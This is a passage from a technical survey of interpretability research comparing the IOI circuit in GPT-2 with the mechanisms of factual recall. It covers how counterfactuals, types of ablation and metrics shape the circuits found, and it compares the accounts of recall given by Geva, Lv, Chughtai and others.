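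In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) conclude that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name, which differs from producing the correct name. They therefore pair each prompt with one fixed counterfactual, and the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describe a competition that used the same pairs.

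A well-known early method for studying factual recall corrupts the subject with random noise instead of replacing it with another name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped subjects instead, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high and no longer stood out.

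Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On IOI, the name movers normally give the correct name an attention of 0.58. A swap preserved this pattern with the names reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. They recommend swaps where possible, although they do not claim that the results from noise are illusory. An IOI circuit found with swaps and a recall circuit found with noise could therefore differ only because the methods differ.

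### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation raises the same issue, since the replacement value determines which information survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit it. Even when the program is known, the correct circuit depends on whether we count tracking position as part of the task.

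For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name. In factual recall, the equivalent mechanism makes the model output a capital city. Replacing activations with their average over many prompts of the form "The capital of X is" preserves that mechanism's effect and removes only what depends on the country.

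Resample ablation can also insert evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation, the fully ablated model answered correctly about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation, the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, and both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original researchers, who wanted to locate the recall, not find a complete circuit. Resampling from three unrelated names in IOI is a milder test because it doesn't insert evidence for "John".

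Mean ablation is sometimes the stricter choice. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resample ablation to find circuits that complete the documentation of a Python function. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation produced much more complete ones.

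"Mean ablation" covers several procedures. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each template, which preserved each position's grammatical role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads in the IOI circuit, pooled all positions in 96 IOI prompts into one average. That average mixes grammatical roles and comes from prompts that all repeat a name. The paper also tried zeros, resampling and random values. Its own ranking of heads was stable across all four methods, but the score of a simpler ranking, based on ablating one head at a time, ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with averages.

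Sometimes the type of ablation makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt. Such agreement makes a result more convincing, and rerunning the main experiments with a second type of ablation is an easy way to check for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures necessity and specificity with zero ablation, then repeats the measurements with mean ablation.

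### How far the IOI score moves

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to disrupt a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choice on all six.

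They then rescored the IOI circuit, keeping its heads and connections but changing the evaluation. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections (edges) but got their score of 87% by ablating whole heads (nodes), using averages and only the token positions where each head has a role.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
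| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Consistently lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Steadily higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher than averaging first |

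On this scale, a score below 0% means the circuit favours the wrong name. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges. The median over 100% is particularly awkward because it comes from ablating edges at specific positions, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

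Scores varied between prompts even when the method stayed the same. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large because each one is divided by the model's own logit difference on that prompt, which can be close to zero. For the same reason, averaging the per-prompt percentages can give a different result from averaging the logit differences first and then dividing.

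Averages can hide such errors. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, its average matches the model's exactly, and the original faithfulness gap is 0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute difference on each prompt before averaging, which gives an error of 2. They then compare the error with the effect of switching the whole input to the counterfactual:

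proportion explained = 1 − (average error of the hypothesis / average effect of switching the input)

This measure can also fall below 0%, but for a different reason than the score used by Miller and colleagues. It does so when the hypothesis is further from the model's behaviour than a hypothesis in which no path matters.

Testing edges instead of nodes raised the score for IOI, but it can also lower it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied circuits in Pythia models that copy a repeated sequence of tokens. Keeping only the connections selected for the circuit gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points lower than keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components. One likely reason for the different results is that some of the extra connections in IOI work against the correct name, so removing them helps. The metrics also differ, because a recovered logit difference can exceed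 100% and accuracy cannot.

### The metric and the wrong answer

Probability is a poor metric for finding heads that suppress the answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in an IOI prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to about 0.0005. Suppression could barely reduce it further, so neither of the two negative name movers was detectable, although the logit difference could still reveal both. Probability would have the same problem in recall, since "Paris" is very unlikely after "The capital of Italy is". A study that used probability on such prompts could miss the suppressing heads and report that recall has none.

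The metric can also change where a fact appears to be processed. Using swapped subjects in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability but 1.22 for the logit difference. Only the probability result gives much support to the idea that the last token has a special role.

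The choice of wrong answer determines which effects cancel out of the logit difference. A head that raises the logits of all capital cities equally adds the same amount to "Paris" and "Rome", so it has no effect on the difference. If the wrong answer is "Lyon", that head does affect the difference, and a head that raises everything French cancels instead. In IOI the usual wrong answer, "John", is a name from the prompt, and heads that raise all names cancel. The closest match in recall is therefore the capital of another country that the prompt mentions.

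### Leaving out the MLPs

Run 3 of path patching fixes the heads between the sender and the receiver but not the MLPs, so a head's "direct" effect includes the effect of its output through those MLPs. Wang and colleagues accepted this because IOI mainly requires moving a name from one position to another, which only attention heads can do. Ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the MLPs do matter, but none of them has to supply the answer because "Mary" is already in the prompt.

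In recall, an MLP may do this. According to Lv and colleagues, head 10.0 carries "France" to the last position and a later MLP turns the prediction towards "Paris". Path patching from this head to the output would attribute the combined effect to the head, which would then appear to move the answer. To separate the two contributions, a researcher can repeat run 3 with the later MLPs also held at their original outputs. In an invented example, patching the head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 when the MLPs respond and by 0.3 when they are fixed. About 1.7 of the effect then depends on the MLPs, so it would be a mistake to call the head a mover of the answer.

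A different problem with ablating MLPs is that it tends to damage unrelated abilities too. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the circuits that models use to grade text also harmed factual knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of true-or-false factual claims was 81.5% for the intact model and 84.0% after they set the circuit's nine MLPs and one head to zero. Zeroing random sets of the same size reduced it to 48.0%, about chance. A fall in recall after ablating several MLPs is therefore evidence that those MLPs store the fact only if it exceeds the fall from ablating a random set.

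Researchers also differ in how many MLPs they intervene on at once. Early studies of recall restored several adjacent layers together. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten layers jointly gave a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may perform one computation together, or the joint patch may keep corrupted information out. Either way, a strong "MLP stage" in recall is not comparable with a measurement of single heads in IOI.

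### Designing counterfactuals for a fact

The simplest counterfactual for "The capital of France is" replaces "France" with "Italy". It could expose components that carry the country's identity, retrieve its capital or move the result to the last position. It would miss components that respond to "capital of" or find the country by its position in the sentence, because that phrase and position are the same in both prompts. If "Rome" is the wrong answer, it would also miss heads that suppress other French cities. Those heads might be detected if the wrong answer were "Lyon", because activations from the Italian prompt would no longer suppress "Lyon".

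*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs of this type, such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", but adds a list of possible answers to each prompt. The list makes the correct token easy to define, but it also puts the answer in the prompt, so a head could copy "Italy" from it. If a name mover mattered on these prompts, the reason might be that the list made recall more like IOI.

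Changing the relation but not the country, as in "The language of France is", could expose components that read the relation and select the matching attribute, while excluding those that only carry "France". But the answer also changes from a city to a language, so components that make cities in general more likely will appear too. A better pair is "The capital city of Australia is" and "The largest city of Australia is", because both answers, Canberra and Sydney, are cities. This pair only works if the model completes both prompts correctly. Neither pair has a second subject, so neither can show how a model filters one out.

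That requires a prompt with a competing subject, such as "France and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of France is". Several counterfactuals are possible, and they isolate different signals.

| Counterfactual | What changes | Stage it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| "France and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of Italy is" | The country in question, and so which country is repeated | Detection, suppression and moving, all mixed together |
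| "Italy and France signed a treaty. The capital of France is" | The positions of the two countries in the first sentence | Detection, if it works by position |
| "Spain and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of France is" | Whether any country is repeated | Detection of a repeat |
| "France and Spain signed a treaty. The capital of France is" | The competing country | Suppression of Italy or Rome |

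The first row is the direct equivalent of replacing the second "John" with "Mary". It is the least informative about stages, because a head that only carries the country from the second sentence to the last position would respond to it the same way as a detecting head.

The second row gives a sharper test, because the possible outcomes differ in sign. Suppose a researcher patches the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from this counterfactual into the original prompt. In IOI, these heads steer the movers' attention away from the position of the repeated name. If they do the same in recall, the patch will steer attention away from Italy, and the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" should rise. If the signal instead steers attention toward the repeated country in recall, the difference should fall. If the model reads the country only from the second sentence, the difference should not change.

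For the last row, the direction of the effect shows whether a head suppresses or promotes "Rome". Patching a head that suppresses "Rome" should remove some of that suppression and lower the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", while patching one that promotes "Rome" should raise the difference.

The same approach works for other multi-step tasks. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a separate set of prompt pairs for each step of a logical deduction. One set locates heads that read a rule's content, and another locates heads that select which rule to apply.

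### Settings to match before comparing circuits

A fair comparison between IOI and factual recall uses the same model for both tasks and only prompts, including counterfactual ones, that the model completes correctly. GPT-2 small is convenient for IOI but recalls few facts, and even GPT-2 XL correctly completed only 49.0% of the factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda used. Some other settings cannot be identical in the two tasks and need equivalents.

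| Setting | IOI | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two names, one repeated | Two countries, one repeated |
| Counterfactual with the opposite answer | Repeat the other name | Ask about the other country |
| Wrong answer | The repeated name | The capital of the other country |
| Prompts for averages | Three unrelated names in the same template | Three unrelated countries in the same template |

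The remaining settings can be the same for both tasks: the choice of nodes or edges, token positions, type of ablation, whether the intervention disrupts or repairs, normalisation and order of averaging. The treatment of MLPs should also match, even though they could be left out for IOI. The circuit-finding method, its threshold and the resulting circuit size need to match too, because larger circuits overlap more by chance.

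Even then, two circuits for the same task will not be identical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits repeatedly under the same conditions and got different connections each time, although the circuits did the same computation. The overlap between IOI and recall therefore needs to be compared with the overlap between repeated extractions on IOI alone. The study also checked that its method can detect a real difference. Small transformers learned to follow one cue by copying a token from the prompt and another cue by answering from memory. In six models where direct ablation had confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, the method found circuits that differed in both their connections and what they could do.

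## Evidence from tracing factual recall directly

Most researchers who trace factual recall ask where in the model information about a subject becomes available, how it reaches the last position, and which components turn it into an answer. They did not set out to find the IOI stages, though some borrow tools and terms from IOI work, including path patching and "mover head".

### How facts build up at the subject

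Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the noise method that Zhang and Nanda later compared with swapping subjects. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run.

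Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then held the MLPs at that token in their noisy state while restoring vectors from lower layers. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, so a clean representation of the subject helps only if later MLPs can process it. Holding the attention outputs in their noisy state caused no comparable loss.

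They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and add its memorised properties, which attention in higher layers copies to the last position. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that an MLP in the middle layers can supply a fact, but not that the model normally stores it there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that other researchers have changed facts by editing layers that tracing did not pick out. The peak at the subject's last token also shrank considerably when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead of adding noise.

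To examine what the vector at that token contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured the share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share was close to 50% in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It was 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, before any layer had acted.

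Most of this enrichment comes from the early MLPs. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Miller and colleagues rescored the Pythia-2.8B circuit from Google DeepMind's 2023 study of athletes and sports. That study also traced the lookup to early MLPs at the last token of the athlete's name, but failed to explain how the individual neurons perform it.

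Enrichment resembles the detection stage of IOI in that the model stores information at an earlier token and later heads collect it. But the detecting heads in IOI compare two occurrences of a name, whereas enrichment needs only one mention of the subject and does not compare it with anything else in the prompt.

### How the answer reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues tested when information moves by blocking the last position from attending to chosen tokens across several adjacent layers. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect came in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's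 information does. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

To find out what the attention heads bring from the subject, Geva and colleagues next recorded an "extraction event" whenever the token that scored highest in an attention layer's output was also the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had at least one such event, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs at the last position. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, and to 31.5% when they blocked it from attending to the remaining tokens.

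Just before an extraction event, the answer was on average about the 1,000th strongest token in the subject's vector, and the attention layer moved it to first place. The heads therefore do more than pass on the strongest tokens. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since its rate fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector. Some facts seem to be stored in the heads themselves, because in 30.2% of extraction events at least one head's OV matrix mapped a token of the subject to the answer without enrichment.

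Geva and colleagues therefore describe recall in three steps. Early MLPs enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute. The last two steps most resemble the IOI circuit. In IOI, S-inhibition heads alter the queries of the name movers, and in their account of recall, the relation forms the query that later heads use to read from the subject.

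The evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence for the order of the steps. Blocking the relation tokens removes the relation from everything that follows, so the fall in extraction could come from the heads' queries or from some other route. Separating the two would require changing the relation while holding the queries fixed. About a third of the prompts also had no extraction event in attention, and reading intermediate vectors as vocabulary scores is only approximate, especially in early layers.

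### Four contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the last step more closely and found a process less like a pipeline. They studied ten relations in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their method, direct logit attribution, computes how much a component's output adds to each token's logit. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, they could also split its contribution into parts from the subject and the relation.

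They classified a head as a subject head if the part from the subject was more than ten times the part from the relation, as a relation head if the reverse was true, and otherwise as mixed. These heads and the MLPs make four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads raise attributes of the subject. For the Colosseum, these include "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads raise many possible answers to the question, such as "Italy", "Spain" and "France", with little regard to the subject.
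- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position raise many possible answers, much as relation heads do.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these contributions can select an answer to "The capital of France is".

| Token | Added by subject heads | Added by relation heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither kind of head singles out "Paris", but only "Paris" receives both contributions. Nothing has to suppress "Rome".

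The same can happen within one head. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the mixed head 22.15 adds 1.03 to "basketball" from the relation, slightly less than the 1.08 it adds to "games". It adds another 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject, which puts that token first overall, with a total of 1.43 against 1.35 for "games".

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Chughtai and colleagues left several suppressing components out of this calculation, so the shares cover only contributions that raise the answer's logit. They also removed each kind of contribution from the final logits while leaving its effect on later components intact. For capital cities, this increased the model's loss (its prediction error) by 67% for subject heads, 206% for relation heads, 91% for mixed heads and 223% for MLPs. The balance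 varied with the relation, and removing subject heads increased the loss by only 17% for sports but by 250% for the country in which a landmark stands.

### Why addition fits poorly with a pipeline

In a serial pipeline, each stage affects the answer through the next. In IOI, for example, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers. In the additive account, removing the relation heads leaves the subject heads' output unchanged. "Paris" loses one source of support and, in the invented example, would tie with "French".

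Chughtai and colleagues found some direct evidence of this independence. Subject heads often extract an attribute whether or not it is relevant to the prompt, so the model still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. On sports prompts, replacing the outputs of the five strongest relation heads with their outputs for another athlete did not reduce performance on average. On country prompts, the same replacement slightly reduced the logit difference. Only a handful of subject heads, all concerned with countries, attended more to the subject when the relation matched the attribute they extract, as Geva and colleagues' third step requires. Chughtai and colleagues judged this mechanism relatively unimportant.

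However, direct logit attribution somewhat favours an additive picture. The logits of any transformer are approximately a sum of its components' outputs, and the method measures only what each component adds to that sum, not what shaped the component's output. Subject heads, for instance, read a vector that earlier MLPs have enriched, so they depend serially on those MLPs. The evidence for addition is therefore that the contributions differ in kind and that one hardly changes when the information behind another changes.

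The serial part may also be larger in bigger models. In Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 attended only to the relation but still raised each athlete's correct sport. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had moved information about the athlete to the relation tokens. When they blocked attention from those tokens to the athlete's name, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete.

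The choice of metric also affects how similar the two tasks look. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the logit difference does not explain why the model predicts a name at all in IOI. In recall, the relation heads promote answers of the right kind, such as cities. Measuring only the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would mainly identify the heads that read the subject, making recall look more like IOI than it is.

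### Passing the country's name to a later MLP

Lv and colleagues give a different account of how information moves from the subject to the last position. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small and 225 prompts, made from 15 countries and 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". They first converted the vector at the last position after each layer into probabilities. The country's name became prominent at layer 9, where its probability could reach about 50%, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

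Path patching to the output identified heads 9.8 and 10.0 as the most helpful. Both attend mainly to the country. Like the name movers in IOI, they write more of a name the more they attend to it, with a correlation of 0.77 for head 9.8 and 0.90 for head 10.0. Head 9.8 can also do part of the lookup, since its OV matrix yields some capitals even when its input is just the embedding of a country. Head 10.0 cannot do this, but it is active in a wider range of tasks. It remained active when Lv and colleagues asked about the developers of products instead, while head 9.8 did not.

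The next step takes place in the MLP of layer 9. Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in that layer and the incoming vector, plus a constant:

MLP output ≈ b + w_0 h_0 + … + w_11 h_11 + w_r x

Here h_0 to h_11 are the head outputs, x is the vector that entered the layer, and b is the constant. The MLP reinforces heads with positive weights and partly cancels the output of heads with negative ones. Head 9.8 had the highest weight, 0.08, and most of the others were negative, down to −0.64 for head 9.11. Lv and colleagues describe this as making head 9.8 stand out. On these figures, the MLP adds only 8% to head 9.8's output, so it makes the head stand out more by cancelling other heads than by amplifying this one.

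The lookup happens in the MLP of layer 10, where the prediction changes from "France" to "Paris". This MLP's output favours neither token when read as vocabulary scores. Lv and colleagues therefore examined the constant b in the plane defined by the model's output vectors for "France" and "Paris". In that plane, b points almost exactly from "France" towards "Paris", with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.361 for the MLP's whole output.

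This is less conclusive than it looks, because a random direction in a plane would match that closely about one time in ten. The result recurs on templates that put the country before the word "capital" (0.944) and in GPT-2 large (0.821), but it is weaker in GPT-2 medium (0.661). More basically, b is the same for every country, so it cannot contain a separate entry for each capital. It can turn "France" into "Paris" and "Italy" into "Rome" only if the step from country to capital is roughly the same in both cases, or if earlier components have already supplied the particular capital, which head 9.8 may partly do.

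### Suppression of correct predictions

After layer 10, the probability of the capital falls again. Lv and colleagues trace this to two processes in the last layer. Most of that layer's attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt and write common words or fragments, such as "and" and "the", which dilutes the answer. The MLP then moves the prediction towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text. When Lv and colleagues restricted the heads' attention to the last position and subtracted the MLP's constant, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

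They suggest that this protects the model from large losses when a confident prediction is wrong. They saw the fall in other models and tasks too, but could check their explanation of the MLP's part only in the GPT-2 family, because they lacked word frequencies for the other models' training text. The effect has little in common with S-inhibition, because it comes after the answer has formed, favours common words rather than any particular competitor, and would probably barely change the difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

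Two other heads do connect recall to the IOI circuit. Path patching showed that heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers of IOI, suppress the correct capital. When Lv and colleagues removed the country's identity from these heads' outputs, the probability of the capital increased only slightly. The clearer change was weaker suppression of the country's name in layer 10. This is consistent with copy suppression, since "France" appears in the prompt and the model is already predicting it by layer 9. Copy suppression lowers the right answer in IOI, but in recall it mostly lowers the country's name, which is a wrong answer.

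### Where the two accounts disagree

Geva et al. and Lv et al. disagree about whether the model looks up the fact before or after information moves from the subject to the last position. According to Geva et al., early MLPs add facts at the subject, and attention heads then extract the answer from there. According to Lv et al., attention heads carry the country's name to the last position, where a deep MLP then converts it into the answer.

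Some of the difference may arise because Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while Lv and colleagues did most of their analysis on GPT-2 small. But Lv and colleagues report broadly the same steps in models up to Llama-2 7B, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two mechanisms can also coexist. Geva and colleagues found that MLPs at the last position produced the answer on 31.3% of prompts, and Lv and colleagues found an attention head that turns countries into capitals.

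A direct test would replace the subject's vector with its version from before enrichment, which still identifies the country, in every layer where later heads read it. If the heads only pass on the name, the model should still answer "Paris", but if they extract the answer, the model should fail. Geva and colleagues made almost the same replacement and found that extraction by attention fell, but they did not report whether the model's final answer changed.

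### Circuits for whole relations

Yao and colleagues searched for circuits automatically instead of testing particular steps. In GPT-2 medium, they set one connection at a time to zero and deleted it if the log-probability of the right answer changed by less than a threshold. They repeated this for 14 kinds of knowledge, using examples that the model almost always got right. They then checked how often each circuit alone ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens. They call this a test of completeness, but in Wang and colleagues' terms it measures faithfulness.

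The circuits kept less than 10% of the model's connections and scored 0.73 on average on the examples used to find them, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On new examples, they averaged 0.47, compared with 0.44 for the model and 0 for random circuits of the same size. Scores varied widely between relations. For the official languages of countries, the circuit scored 0.75 on new examples and the model scored 0.16. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise in the full model, but a circuit that does so much better than the model is not a faithful copy of it. For capital cities, the circuit was perfect on the examples used to find it, but both it and the model scored 0 on new ones, so we can't tell from this result whether the circuit applies to other capitals.

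Yao and colleagues traced the fact "The official language of France is French" through its circuit. "French" becomes the leading prediction after the MLP of layer 17, which receives input from three heads. Head 14.13 attends to the relation and writes words such as "language". Yao and colleagues describe head 14.7 as extracting an attribute from "France". This supports Geva and colleagues on what the heads carry, although an MLP at the last position is still needed to make the answer the leading prediction, as Lv and colleagues would expect. However, Yao and colleagues found that the answer rose gradually through the early and middle layers, with no sudden extraction in the later ones.

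Yao and colleagues also found that an earlier relation head, 7.14, strongly influences head 14.7. Head 7.14's output contains the names of several languages, including "Arabic", and they hypothesize that it may signal to head 14.7 what to extract. If so, and if the signal works by changing head 14.7's query, this would be the closest known counterpart to the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers, though it would direct head 14.7 towards a type of answer rather than away from a competing name.

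### Recall during training and in newer models

The heads involved in recall change as a model learns. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, compared 40 training checkpoints of OLMo-7B with the finished model, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used 160 facts across ten relations and traced each prediction back through the model, keeping only the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then grouped heads by whether they contributed to text in general, to subjects and answers, to the answers of one relation, or to the answer of a single fact.

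Between the first checkpoint and the finished model, the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-specific heads from 8 to 78, and fact-specific heads from 11 to 99. The fact-specific group also had the highest turnover. Hakimi and colleagues measured its stability by dividing the number of heads that two versions of the model share by the number that appear in either. Between the last checkpoint and the finished model, this was only 0.2. The last checkpoint came at about 200,000 of 650,000 training steps, so the group had plenty of time to change. By then, the model had long been answering most of the location questions correctly.

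The overlap in heads with IOI may therefore depend on when in training a researcher measures it, even if the model can already do both tasks. The four groups do not show whether the heads play the same roles, because they describe which tokens a head helps to predict and not what it does, so a mover and a suppressing head could belong to the same group. The MLPs changed less during training, so the lookup may be more stable than the routes to and from it.

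The roles of MLPs and attention in factual recall also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on both kinds of component in several models. It confirmed that early MLPs are important for recall in GPT-based models, but found that attention mattered more in Qwen-based ones. Geva and colleagues' first step may therefore not be general, and a comparison with IOI in GPT-2 small may not carry over to a Qwen model.

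*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) studies a related task, in which OLMo2-13B and Pythia-12B reproduce memorised text. The heads that mattered across different kinds of text were most common in the early-middle layers of both models. In later layers, their number declined steadily in Pythia, while OLMo2 retained some. The paper hypothesises that early layers prepare the memorised information and later layers activate it. That order resembles enrichment followed by extraction, but it is too general to favour either account of recall, and models may not reproduce memorised passages in the same way that they recall facts about a subject.

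### The steps of recall beside the stages of IOI

The negative heads have their own row in the comparison below because they act after the three main stages. The last row is for the lookup, which has no counterpart in IOI.

| IOI stage | Closest step in recall | What matches | What does not match | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Enrichment of the subject | Information collects at an earlier token, and later heads read it | In IOI, heads compare two mentions of a name; in recall, mostly MLPs add stored facts after a single mention | Whether enrichment changes when the prompt repeats the subject |
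| Suppress the repeated name | Arrival of the relation at the last position | Information that helps select the answer arrives before the heads that write it have finished | The relation favours a type of answer instead of excluding a candidate, and relation heads mostly act on the output directly | How far the relation works by changing the queries of the heads that read the subject |
| Copy the remaining name | Extraction of the answer, or passing on of the subject's name | Heads at the last position attend to the subject, and heads 9.8 and 10.0 write more of its name the more they attend | Extraction writes a token other than the one attended to, and passing on the name does not supply the answer | Whether redirecting a head to another country makes it write that country's capital or only its name |
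| Oppose the copy | Lowering of the country's name | Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are active in both tasks and lower a name that appears in the prompt | In IOI the name is the right answer, and in recall it is a wrong one | Whether the effect in recall depends on the model already predicting the country |
| None | Lookup of the fact | Nothing | IOI does not require a stored fact | How much of the lookup happens at the subject and how much at the last position |

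## Evidence from attention heads shared between tasks

A more direct way to compare two tasks is to trace both in the same model with the same method and see which attention heads matter in each. Merullo and colleagues did this in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, comparing IOI with a task about coloured objects and, in an appendix, with recall of capital cities.

### A second task that uses most of the IOI heads

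The Colored Objects task gives the model one solved example and then a new question, which lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. As in IOI, the prompt contains the answer and wrong candidates. GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours, but it chooses the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On IOI it ranks the correct name higher every time.

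Merullo and colleagues used path patching on 1,000 colour prompts, with counterfactuals that changed only which object the question asked about. Working back from the output, they found mover heads that copy a colour from the list. Two of these, 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference and are also important movers in IOI. They then found three heads that change the movers' queries, which they call content gatherers (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15). Further back, they found duplicate token and induction heads, such as 6.4 and 9.3, which detect that the object in the question also appears in the list.

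The content gatherers act at the same stage of the circuit as the S-inhibition heads, but they direct the mover heads towards a candidate (the colour of the object in the question) rather than away from one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Blocking three random heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

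When each step of the search keeps the top 2% of heads, the two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one (78%). Three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the colour circuit. The overlap figure weights every head equally, although the content gatherers and S-inhibition heads are the ones that determine which candidate the movers copy.

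The S-inhibition heads were active on the colour task. Head 12.3, for instance, attended to the three colours in the list and to the answer of the solved example, but did not favour the wrong colours. Patching these heads improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so their normal output slightly reduced performance. The negative mover, 19.1, mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is inactive.

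### Repairing the colour task

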